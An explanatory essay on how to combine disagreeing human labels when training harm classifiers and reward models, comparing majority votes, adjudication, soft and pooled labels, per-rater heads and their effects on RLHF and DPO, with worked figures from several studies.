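A trusted reviewer's harmful labels on split items can still often be wrong. Suppose 5% of items are harmful, and two raters each catch 80% of harmful items and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. An item they split on has a 9% chance of being harmful. If a reviewer who is right 95% of the time then flags it, the chance rises to only 64%, so 36% of the reviewer's harmful labels on split items would be wrong. The error rate would probably be higher in practice, since split items tend to be harder than average.

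*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used adjudication. Redwood trained a classifier to block any sentence in a computer-generated story that introduced an injury to a character. The labelling procedure still illustrates the problem well, though the classifier is small and old by current standards. The written rule was fairly precise. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and raters were supposed to follow the most natural reading of the text.

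For 89% of the training snippets, only one rater gave a judgement, so most labelling errors could not show up as disagreements. The rest had at least two. If raters disagreed, the team used a staff member's label where there was one, and otherwise the most common answer. Ties went to the most injurious answer ("Yes" over "Unsure", and "Unsure" over "No"), and the team counted "Unsure" as an injury when training the classifier. If two contractors and no staff member judged a snippet, it therefore counted as an injury when either contractor answered "Yes" or "Unsure" (an any-flag rule).

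The team was more careful with the test data. Two raters judged every snippet, and a more trusted auditor settled the splits. On 100,033 ordinary snippets, the raters split on 391, or 0.391%. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.92, which is very high and probably reflects both the precise rule and the easy material. On adversarial snippets, which contractors had rewritten to get injuries past the classifier, the raters split on 351, or 10.2%. (That percentage implies about 3,440 snippets, more than twice the 1,584 in the final adversarial test set, so it must refer to a larger pool.)

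Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the form had no "Unsure" option for test raters, due to a misunderstanding with the vendor. Ziegler and colleagues say that the raters therefore labeled many borderline adversarial snippets "Yes".

### More splits than failures

Although small, the split rate of 0.391% was higher than the classifier's miss rate of 0.08%. The first version of the classifier missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the ordinary test set, and so did the final version, which the team had trained on adversarial examples. The auditor had decided 391 labels to measure a result that depended on two snippets.

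Most of those decisions couldn't affect the number of misses, because the classifier blocked nearly everything that resembled an injury, along with about a quarter of harmless snippets. Only decisions about split snippets that the classifier let through could change the count. Suppose the auditor called 200 of the 391 harmless, and the classifier had let through 5% of these, or ten snippets. A stricter auditor who labeled those ten snippets as injuries would have raised the number of misses from 2 to 12, with no change to the classifier.

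A more lenient auditor could have broken the reported tie of two misses each between the first and final versions. Ziegler and colleagues published the missed snippets with their own comments. In one of the final version's misses, a character tells Logan that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met. The researchers thought this probably implied an injury or illness, but noted that he could have been drunk. In the other, someone mentions a "past life", which implies a death and so is "technically injurious". An auditor lenient enough to accept both snippets would have counted no misses for the final version and one for the first, a clear reference to a dead character.

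Neither result would be strong evidence of which version was better, because the miss counts are so small. Even if every label were correct, two misses out of 2,447 would be compatible with a true miss rate between 0.01% and 0.3%.

Adjudication also can't correct an injury that both raters missed, because the auditor never sees it. The number of splits gives a rough estimate of how many there were. If raters err independently and equally often, the expected number of injuries that both miss is

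(injuries on which they split)² / (4 × injuries that both flagged)

If half of the 391 splits were real injuries, then both raters flagged about 2,250 others, and the formula gives about four injuries labelled harmless in the test set (196² / 9,000). That is twice the number of misses the team counted for the final classifier. The true number could be higher if raters tended to overlook the same subtle hints.

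The adversarial result is less fragile, although its split rate is 26 times higher. Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to find a snippet that fooled the classifier, and adversarial training doubled that time from 13 to 26 minutes when contractors used the team's rewriting tool. A tie-breaking rater decided whether disputed snippets counted as successes. In the final test set, 84% of submitted snippets counted as injuries. If a different tie-breaker had rejected another tenth of all submissions, the average time per success would have risen by about 14%, which is small compared with a doubling. The result would be more fragile if the disputed snippets were concentrated among attacks on the later classifier, which is possible because the researchers found those attacks somewhat less blatant.

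A team therefore has to compare the split rate with the size of the effect it wants to measure. A simple check is to score the classifier twice, counting every split item as harmful the first time and as harmless the second. If the conclusion changes, the team can give several reviewers the split items that the classifier let through, without telling them how anyone else voted. There may be only a dozen or so of these items, so reviewing them would take much less work than relabelling the test set.

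## Keeping the split in the training target

Voting and adjudication both give the classifier a single answer for each item, which hides how the raters split. A team can instead train on the split by using soft labels or pooled labels. The two are stored differently, but a classifier learns almost the same thing from either.

### The same loss in two formats

Suppose *m* raters judge an item, *k* of them flag it, and the classifier gives it the score *s*. For a soft label, log loss becomes cross-entropy, which weights the two penalties by the share of raters on each side:

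−(k/m) log *s* − (1 − k/m) log(1 − s)

With pooled labels, the item appears *m* times in the data. Each of the *k* harmful copies has a loss of −log *s* and each of the *m* − *k* harmless copies has a loss of −log(1 − s), so the average over the copies is

(1/m) × [−k log *s* − (m − k) log(1 − s)]

Multiplying out the bracket gives the first formula again.

One of three raters flagged the flat-Earth reply. If the classifier scores the reply at 0.2, the soft label gives a loss of 1/3 × 1.609 + 2/3 × 0.223 = 0.685. The pooled copies have losses of 1.609, 0.223 and 0.223, which also average 0.685. Both versions have their lowest loss at s = 1/3, so training raises the score. The majority label would push the same score down towards 0. (Some teams use KL divergence instead of cross-entropy. It subtracts an amount that depends only on the votes, so training is unaffected.)

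Soft and pooled labels differ only in how much each item counts. Pooling adds up one loss per rater, so an item with five raters counts two and a half times as much as an item with two. The weighting matters only when the classifier can't tell some kinds of message apart, because otherwise the best score for each kind is its flag share, whatever its weight. Suppose the classifier can't distinguish some medical questions, which have five raters each and a flag share of 0.1, from an equal number of other messages with two raters each and a flag share of 0.4. It would score them all at 0.25 with soft labels and at 0.19 with pooled labels. Soft labels suit a team that wants every message to count equally. Multiplying each item's soft-label loss by its number of raters gives the pooled loss.

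### Scores that track the flag share

For items of one kind, the average soft label equals the share of people who would flag them, however many raters judged each item. An ideal classifier trained on soft labels therefore outputs that share. A team that wants to block anything that at least 20% of people would flag can set the cut-off at 0.2, without the conversion formulas that hard labels need.

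A classifier trained on majority labels gives more extreme scores as the number of raters per item increases. If 40% of people would flag an item, an ideal classifier trained on these labels scores it at 0.35 with three raters, 0.32 with five and 0.21 with fifteen.

Soft labels also keep more of the information in the votes. Take 100 items with a flag share of 0.1 and 100 with a flag share of 0.2, with three raters per item. The expected gap between the two groups' average soft labels is 3.5 standard errors. With hard labels, it is 3.2 under the any-flag rule, 2.2 under the majority rule and 0.7 under the unanimity rule.

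The share of raters who flagged an item is the wrong target, though, if the policy gives a clear answer for each case and the raters are just making mistakes. A team can still use a soft target then, but it should be the probability of harm that a method such as Dawid–Skene estimates.

### One output for each rater

A soft label records how many raters flagged an item but not which ones. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) argues that the raters' identities matter because each rater's judgements follow a pattern. A majority vote can label one sentence as hate speech and a very similar one as harmless only because different people judged them.

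The paper's solution is a model with a separate output for each rater. A shared encoder, the large part of the network, turns the text into a list of numbers. Each rater has a head, a small final layer that uses those numbers to predict that rater's label. Training on a rater's label updates the encoder and that rater's head but not the other heads, so the encoder learns from the whole dataset while each head learns only from the items its rater labelled. The trained model can predict how every rater would label a new message, including kinds of message that some of them rarely saw.

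*Dealing with Disagreements* reports results that match or beat those of the baseline models on seven subjective tasks. It also reports that its uncertainty estimates correlated better with the raters' disagreement than standard estimates did.

A guardrail still has to make one decision, so the team needs a rule for combining the heads' scores. Suppose three heads give a message scores of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, and the cut-off is 0.5. The average is 0.62, so a guardrail that averages the scores blocks the message. A majority vote lets it through, because only one score is above 0.5. A rule that blocks a message when any score is above the cut-off would block it.

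Averaging the heads is therefore still aggregation. If each head is accurate, the average estimates the share of these raters who would flag the message, as a soft label does. Unlike soft labels, separate heads let the team change the rule without retraining, or weight some groups of raters more heavily, as a method called jury learning does. They also correct for uneven assignment of raters to questions. If the strictest raters judged most of the medical questions, soft labels would make those questions look more harmful than they are, while separate heads would distinguish the raters' strictness from the content.

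This correction only works if each rater has judged enough items to train a head. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how much they agree and trains one model per group, aggregating only at the final prediction. It reports better performance than either majority labels or individual rater models, with less computation. Grouping also gives each model more data, but it loses the differences between raters within a group.

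### When aggregating first is better

Two theoretical papers from 2022 ask whether a team should aggregate labels before training, and at first sight they give conflicting advice.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compare a simple classifier trained on every label with one trained on majority votes. In their model, each item has a position relative to a boundary, and raters disagree more often about items close to it. If the classifier correctly describes how the chance of a flag changes with distance, using all the labels is better in two ways:

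- **It learns the boundary faster.** Quadrupling the number of raters cuts the variance of the estimated boundary to about a quarter with all labels, but only to about half with majority votes. A vote among many raters is almost a foregone conclusion unless the item is very close to the boundary, so most majority labels reveal little about where exactly the boundary lies.
- **It gives calibrated scores.** With majority votes, quadrupling the number of raters roughly doubles the log-odds that the classifier reports. Nobody can undo this from the majority labels alone without knowing how many raters voted and how their flags depend on distance.

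The result changes if the classifier assumes the wrong relationship between distance and flags. Extra raters then stop helping the classifier that uses all labels, because more votes don't correct the assumed curve. The majority-vote classifier keeps improving at its slower rate, although its scores are still overconfident. Cheng and colleagues conclude that cleaning the labels first can be worthwhile when a team can't model the raters well.

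They also describe a compromise, which is to estimate each rater's reliability first and then train on all the labels, modelling those from less reliable raters as noisier. If the estimates are good, the classifier learns the boundary at the faster rate. This keeps the useful part of the Dawid–Skene method, the reliability estimates, without reducing each item to one label.

The theory assumes that all raters share the same boundary. Some can be more consistent than others, but each has a 50% chance of flagging an item on the boundary and is more likely to be right than wrong on every other item. This rules out strict or lenient raters and raters with different values. The finding that majority votes are robust therefore applies to careless raters, and doesn't show that voting reliably settles conflicts of values.

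*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each item has a true label and that raters get it wrong at a fixed rate, however clear the item is. Aggregation removes some errors, while separate labels give the model more data. By comparing upper limits on the classifier's error, the paper concludes that a team should keep labels separate when raters make many errors or there are few raters per item, and aggregate otherwise. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three raters is wrong 10.4% of the time, and the majority of fifteen is wrong 0.4% of the time.

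Their formula also depends on the number of items, which the summary leaves out. For two classes and ordinary training, separate labels can have the better limit only if majority voting lowers the error rate by no more than

√(log(1/δ) / 2N)

where *N* is the number of items and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, this is 1.2 percentage points. Even if three raters are each wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote lowers the error rate by 4.8 points, so the formula favours aggregation. For harm datasets of normal size, it would nearly always do so. But these are worst-case limits, and a method with a worse limit can still do better in practice.

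The two papers also differ on the effect of noise. In Cheng and colleagues' model, separate labels have a bigger advantage when raters mostly agree, but Wei and colleagues recommend them when raters make many errors. The results differ because a split vote means different things in the two models. In Cheng and colleagues' model, a two-to-one vote suggests that an item is close to the boundary, which a majority label doesn't record, whereas in Wei and colleagues' model it means only that someone made a mistake. A team that has investigated why its raters disagree is well placed to choose between the two models.

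### Image experiments with conflicting results

Both teams tested their predictions on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. Cheng and colleagues saw little difference between the methods on the full set, where raters were unanimous about more than 80% of the images. On the 441 images with at most 90% agreement, training on all labels gave lower error and better calibration. They found the same on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels per photograph.

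Wei and colleagues found that training on majority votes gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10H than training on separate labels. With 49 labels per image and ordinary training, majority votes scored 81.7% and separate labels 80.8%. Across all their training methods, the advantage of majority votes was statistically significant with 15 or more labels per image.

These results are compatible because the tests differed. Cheng and colleagues picked disputed images and measured how well the classifier predicted individual raters' answers, while Wei and colleagues used mostly easy images and measured accuracy against one correct label.

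The evidence for the other half of Wei and colleagues' advice is weak. On CIFAR-10N, which has three labels per image and an error rate of about 18%, separate labels scored 89.8% and majority votes 89.5% with ordinary training. A significance test across three training methods gave a p-value of 0.708, so the difference could easily be chance. Wei and colleagues read the test backwards, treating p-values above 0.05 as grounds for rejecting the hypothesis of no difference, and concluded that separate labels were better. On two small two-class datasets, aggregation tended to do better even when the simulated raters were wrong 40% of the time. They suggest that voting removes more noise when there are only two classes, as there are with harm labels.

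### Separating soft labels from better labels

Experiments with soft labels often mix up the effect of keeping the split between raters with the effect of collecting more judgements. More judgements can correct a wrong label, which improves a model even if the team then takes a majority vote. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They asked 480 people to judge images of digits, with about six people per image. For each digit from 0 to 9, a rater answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", and "unsure" counted half as much as "yes" in the main soft label. The researchers then trained three small models on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels.

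On the handwritten digits, the new majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of images. On a second set, which software had made by blending two digits, it differed for about 33%. These are the changes in accuracy on images that divided the raters, in percentage points, measured against the new majority label:

| Images | Model | From relabelling | From soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
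| Handwritten | Simple network | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| Handwritten | Deeper network | −0.4 | +4.9 |
| Handwritten | LeNet | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Blended | Simple network | +1.3 | +4.6 |
| Blended | Deeper network | +0.7 | +6.3 |
| Blended | LeNet | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Soft labels therefore helped even when the majority answer stayed the same. The gain for the simple network on handwritten digits is within the variation between training runs, but most of the other gains are larger.

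Soft labels had a bigger effect on predicted probabilities. Pavlovic and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far a model's predictions were from the spread of raters' answers, where 0 is a perfect match. For LeNet on disputed handwritten digits, the divergence fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels. With soft labels, the model was also less confident on images that people were unsure about. The correlation between its confidence and the share of unsure raters was −0.70, compared with −0.47 with majority labels.

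The blended digits came with labels from an existing digit model, so the experiment also tested whether a model's uncertainty can replace human disagreement. It could not in this case, as models trained on those labels matched the labels on 77% to 88% of the disputed images but matched the human majority on only 54% to 56%. This is a reason for caution about labels made this way, though a better labelling model might do better.

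All of this evidence comes from digits and small networks. Telling whether a smudged digit is a 1 or a 7 requires perception but no value judgement, and Pavlovic and colleagues caution against assuming that the results hold for language. Encouragingly, about six judgements per image were enough, whereas earlier work had used about 50.

### Three ways to train on HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* directly compares three versions of BERT trained on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate head for each of the 106 raters who had judged at least 50 training posts, and it averaged the heads' probabilities to make a prediction. "Boundary posts" are those on which the raters split between hateful and offensive and nobody chose normal.

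| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, boundary posts | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts labelled hateful | 0.743 | 0.730 | 0.760 |
| Accuracy, disputed posts labelled offensive | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
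| Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The study concludes that changes to training fail and that teams must instead change how they collect labels. It recommends, for example, using a graded harm scale and raters from the communities that the posts target. Those may be good ideas, but the accuracy figures are poor evidence that the training methods failed.

The accuracy scores appear to use the majority label as the right answer, which favours the first model because it was trained on majority labels. The scores don't measure how well a soft-label model learns the division of opinion among raters, which is what it is meant to learn. If it gives a post a 55% chance of being hateful and a 45% chance of being offensive, and two of the three raters chose offensive, the test marks it wrong.

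With three raters, the majority label is also a noisy measure of what most people would say. Suppose there were only two classes, and the share of people who would flag a post were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across posts. The majority of the whole population would then agree with 94% of unanimous votes and 69% of two-to-one votes. Even a model that always predicted the population's majority view would score 25 points lower on posts with two-to-one votes. The study found a gap of 22 points for the majority-label model. HateXplain has three classes, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of this size could arise without any failure in training.

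The study also reports that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts match the majority, which conflicts with its accuracy figure of 0.579. It reports that 29% of the majority-label model's predictions match a minority label, so the remaining 13% or so presumably match no rater's label.

The majority-label model was right on 59.5% of boundary posts, yet its average confidence was 71% even on the ones it got wrong. Models are usually more confident when they are right, so it was probably overconfident by at least 11 points. The same calculation for the soft-label model gives at least 4 points. That model got about two fewer disputed posts right out of 950. On this evidence, soft labels reduced overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

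The model with separate heads classified about 32 fewer disputed posts correctly, with a large drop on those labelled offensive. The published figures imply that accuracy on disputed posts labelled normal rose from about 57% to 71%, so the model seems to have predicted the middle category, offensive, less often. According to the study, averaging the heads can obscure minority views. But averaging alone can't explain the drop, because soft labels also average raters' judgements and the soft-label model didn't have this problem.

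A more likely cause is that many heads had too little data. The training set has about 46,000 judgements, so the 106 heads had at most 435 each on average, and some had as few as 50. Averaging the heads gave one trained on 50 posts the same influence as one trained on thousands. The study also doesn't report repeated training runs, so some of the drop may be specific to this one model. A team could test whether too little data caused the drop by weighting the heads by how many posts their raters judged, or by giving heads only to the raters who judged the most posts.

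## Combining split votes in preference data for reward models

Soft labels and pooled labels also work for comparisons, but a reward model scores each response separately. Training adjusts the scores until the difference between them fits the votes.

### From votes to a reward gap

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

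P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted split depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 in A's favor predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A.

As with a classifier, training with log loss pushes the predicted probability towards *q*, the share of training labels that favour A. The gap is then

r_A − r_B = log(q / (1 − q))

Suppose 60% of all raters prefer A. With pooled or soft labels, *q* is 0.6 and the gap is log 1.5, or 0.41. The majority of three raters favours A with probability 3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ = 0.648, so the gap is 0.61. With five raters, the probability is 0.683 and the gap is 0.77. An agreement filter with three raters cubes the odds, as it does for harm labels. This triples the pooled gap to 1.22, and the filter drops 72% of such comparisons.

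| Raters who prefer A | Pooled or soft labels | Majority of three | Majority of five | Filter, three raters | Comparisons the filter drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.22 | 72% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.16 | 3.30 | 56% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 | 6.59 | 27% |

A gap of 1.22 would be right for a comparison in which 77% of raters preferred A. All the rules favour the same response, so a team that uses the reward model only to pick the best of several drafts may not notice the difference. The size of the gap matters when the team trains a language model against the rewards.

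### What optimisation does with the gap

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times a penalty (the KL divergence) for moving away from the original model. The solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β). If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the trained model's odds of writing A instead of B are

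e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

For the comparison that 60% of raters decide in favour of A, the trained model would choose A this often:

| | Pooled or soft labels | Majority of three | Majority of five | Filter, three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 77% |
| β = 0.25 | 84% | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| β = 0.1 | 98% | 99.8% | 99.95% | over 99.99% |

With pooled labels and a β of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split exactly. With a β of 0.25, users who prefer B get it 16% of the time under pooled labels and 4% of the time under the majority of five. With a β of 0.1, a common setting, they almost never get it under any rule. Keeping the split in the training data therefore protects a minority taste only if the team also limits how hard it optimises.

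Inflating every gap by the same factor is fairly harmless, because a team can cancel it by raising β. The filter triples every gap, so tripling β gives the same trained model. The majority of three multiplies the gaps in the first table by 1.5 to 1.6, so a larger β would nearly cancel that too.

Inflation causes problems when it varies between comparisons. If a team collects one judgement for each comparison of style and takes the majority of five for each comparison of factual accuracy, a 60% preference produces a reward gap of 0.41 for style and 0.77 for accuracy, so the team unintentionally weights accuracy almost twice as heavily. Inflation also matters when the team adds other terms to the reward. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A to B, but the team subtracts 0.5 from A's reward for including medical advice that the user didn't ask for, A ends up 0.09 behind B with pooled labels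 and 0.11 ahead with majority labels from three raters.

### Ties, strength of preference and missing pairs

An even number of raters can split evenly. If each of four raters has a 60% chance of preferring A, this happens 35% of the time. If the team settles these splits with a coin toss, the reward gap between A and B is 0.61, the same as with three raters, so the fourth judgement has no effect on it. If the team drops the splits, the gap rises to 0.98. With soft labels, the splits stay in the data with a target of 0.5, and the gap remains 0.41.

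A rater may also say that two responses are equally good, but the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties. If 30% of raters prefer A, 20% prefer B and 50% call it a tie, dropping the ties leaves a 60:40 split and a gap of 0.41. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives 55:45 and a gap of 0.20. The second method seems more faithful, since half the raters had no strong reason to choose either response.

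The formula also ignores how strongly raters feel. Suppose five raters score both responses from 1 to 5. Three put A one point ahead, and two put B three points ahead. A majority vote favours A, and so do pooled comparisons, by 60% to 40%, but the average score favours B by 0.6 points. A reward model trained to predict the scores, usually by minimising squared error, would learn the average and score B higher. Averaging only makes sense if a three-point difference means about the same to different raters, which is doubtful when some people rarely use the ends of a scale.

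Teams that download a public dataset often can't make these choices because someone else has already made them. Zhang and colleagues note in *Diverging Preferences* that earlier public preference datasets either had one rater per comparison or contained only the combined label. The original release of HelpSteer2 included about 10,000 of some 12,000 pairs after the agreement filter. Zhang and colleagues worked with the creators of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref to release the individual judgements.

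Having individual votes doesn't undo earlier filtering. If five raters judge each comparison and a team removes every 3–2 split, a comparison with a 60% preference for A stays in the data only when the vote is 4–1 or 5–0 in either direction. Pooling all the votes on the remaining comparisons gives a gap of 0.89, more than twice the correct value.

### Ten reasons why preferences diverge

Zhang and colleagues call a pair of responses diverging when raters had opposed preferences and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref raters marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 raters scored the responses, and the researchers counted a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant. Agreement between raters was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

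Length and errors are two of the ten causes that the researchers tagged, sometimes several for one pair:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
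| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors other than rater mistakes influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Two examples show such factors. One HelpSteer2 prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, and one response described the software's virtues while the other imitated its command line. In a MultiPref pair, raters had to choose between two attempts at a refried beans recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

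Different causes of disagreement suggest different treatments. When raters disagree about errors in a response, a majority vote makes sense if most of them can spot the errors. The developer should have a policy on refusals, and a reviewer who knows it can settle those splits better than a vote among raters who may not. Most other splits are about length, format or taste. In these cases, a 60:40 split is useful information about what users want, and pooled labels preserve it. Ambiguous prompts are harder, because the best response may be a clarifying question that neither candidate asks.

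Knowing who gave each rating is unlikely to help much in HelpSteer2, because about 1,000 people judged an average of 75 examples each, which is very little data for estimating one person's taste. MultiPref's 189 raters judged about 225 each.

### Reward models that can't see a split

In theory, a reward model trained on pooled labels should give small gaps to pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, once on majority labels and once on every rater's judgement. They measured the average probability that each model assigned to the response it preferred, where 0.5 means indifference:

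| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, pooled | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters had significant preferences for opposite responses | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
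| All pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

Pooling lowered the models' confidence in every row, as the derivation predicts, and seems to have made it more accurate. On MultiPref, the majority-trained model's choices matched 66% of the raters' judgements, with an average confidence of 76%. The model trained on pooled labels matched 65%, with an average confidence of 65%. On HelpSteer2, both models matched about 68%, with an average confidence of 73% for the majority-trained model and 69% for the pooled one. These comparisons are rough because the confidence figures include tied pairs, which have no right answer.

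However, neither model distinguished diverging pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, the pooled model's confidence was 0.663 when raters diverged and 0.669 when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower for diverging pairs. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores also gave diverging pairs smaller score gaps than agreed ones, but it did not do this for pairs where raters had significant preferences for opposite responses.

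The derivation assumes that the model can tell from the text what share of people would prefer each response. A likely reason for the failure is that people disagree most when two responses are visibly different, for example when one is seven times longer than the other. A reward model that has learned people's average preference for length will score such a pair far apart. It will give two nearly identical responses similar scores, which is consistent with the low confidence on tied pairs.

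### Rewards with a spread

A single score can't record both how good people think a response is on average and how much they disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a normal distribution for each response, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between the rewards of A and B then has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

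where ρ allows for raters who judge similar responses similarly. During training, a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 as a significant one (with the same limits below zero for B). Training fits the predicted shares of these outcomes to the raters' actual judgements, so the method uses ties and strength of preference as well as the winner.

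Suppose the mean difference is 1. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of raters will prefer A and nearly all the others will call it a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 57% will prefer A and 31% will prefer B, most of them significantly. A single-score model trained on the average judgement might give both pairs the same score gap.

The researchers also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. They then measured how well each model's output separated pairs with significantly diverging preferences from pairs on which raters agreed, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a random diverging pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a random agreed pair, so random guessing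 gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, pooled labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier for scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The mean-and-spread model had an AUROC 0.16 higher than the majority-trained model on MultiPref and chose the preferred response just as often. On HelpSteer2, its AUROC gain was about 0.09 to 0.10. The classifier gained 0.16 on that dataset but was about two points less accurate. An older method of training a mean-and-spread model, which ignored ties and strength of preference, had an accuracy of only 0.533 on MultiPref, so ties and strength of preference are probably worth collecting.

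An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest, and the weak baseline may make it look better than it is. The test treated a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement, and every single-score model did worse than guessing. If large gaps go with disagreement on MultiPref, a team could treat a large gap as the sign instead. That would raise the AUROC of Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, from 0.400 to 0.600, which is almost as good as the new method. The team would first have to check the direction on its own data, and the same change would hardly help on HelpSteer2.

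Zhang and colleagues suggest using the new models to find divisive pairs and removing them or handling them separately, since this is cheaper than asking several people about every pair. At this level of accuracy, automatic removal would also discard many pairs that raters agree on. It seems better to send the pairs with the highest scores to more raters.

Language models that judge responses have the same weakness and often pick a winner even when raters disagree. Given a widely used judging prompt, the judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where raters diverged and 73% of pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. When raters diverged and one response complied with a request while the other refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Among the 50 prompts that the researchers' classifier rated most divisive on WildBench, a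 public test of chatbots, 21 had some models complying and others refusing, and WildBench's judge favoured compliance every time. A developer who had chosen to refuse whenever some users would find compliance unsafe would lose points for that policy.

### Five rules in direct preference optimisation

Many teams skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. In the formula for the trained model, a response's probability depends on its reward, so the formula can also be solved for the reward. Apart from a term that cancels in any comparison, the reward is β × log(new probability / original probability). Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for one comparison:

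−log P, where P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(s⁺ − s⁻))

s⁺ is the log of the ratio of the preferred response's new probability to its original one, and s⁻ is the same for the rejected response. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The reward gap is now β(s⁺ − s⁻), so an aggregation rule that inflates the gap changes the language model directly.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared five rules this way. They showed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany responses to prompts about gender, written by a model without safety training. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they agreed that each response was toxic. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 responses. The researchers turned the ratings into pairs of better and worse responses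 and trained seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, most of them versions with safety training removed. (They also trained models on ratings from different demographic groups.)

GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from the untrained models. The number of ratings left is an estimate based on the study's totals.

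| Rule | Change in toxicity | Ratings left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One random rater | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus (an agreement filter) | −0.039 | about 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement works about 53% better than a majority vote, and that disagreement is a safety signal that voting suppresses. But the rules also left very different amounts of data. Raters disagreed at least slightly on 85.3% of the items, so full consensus kept only about 15%. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that this rule leaves fewer examples, but don't give the size of each training set. A model trained on a twentieth of the ratings would probably change less even if raters' disagreements contained no useful information.

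The random-rater rule helps separate the two explanations because it uses raw individual ratings, as the first rule does, but only one per response. Cutting the data to about a third shrank the effect from −0.242 to −0.146, slightly weaker than the majority vote's. So keeping all ratings may have done better than voting simply because it provides about three times as much data.

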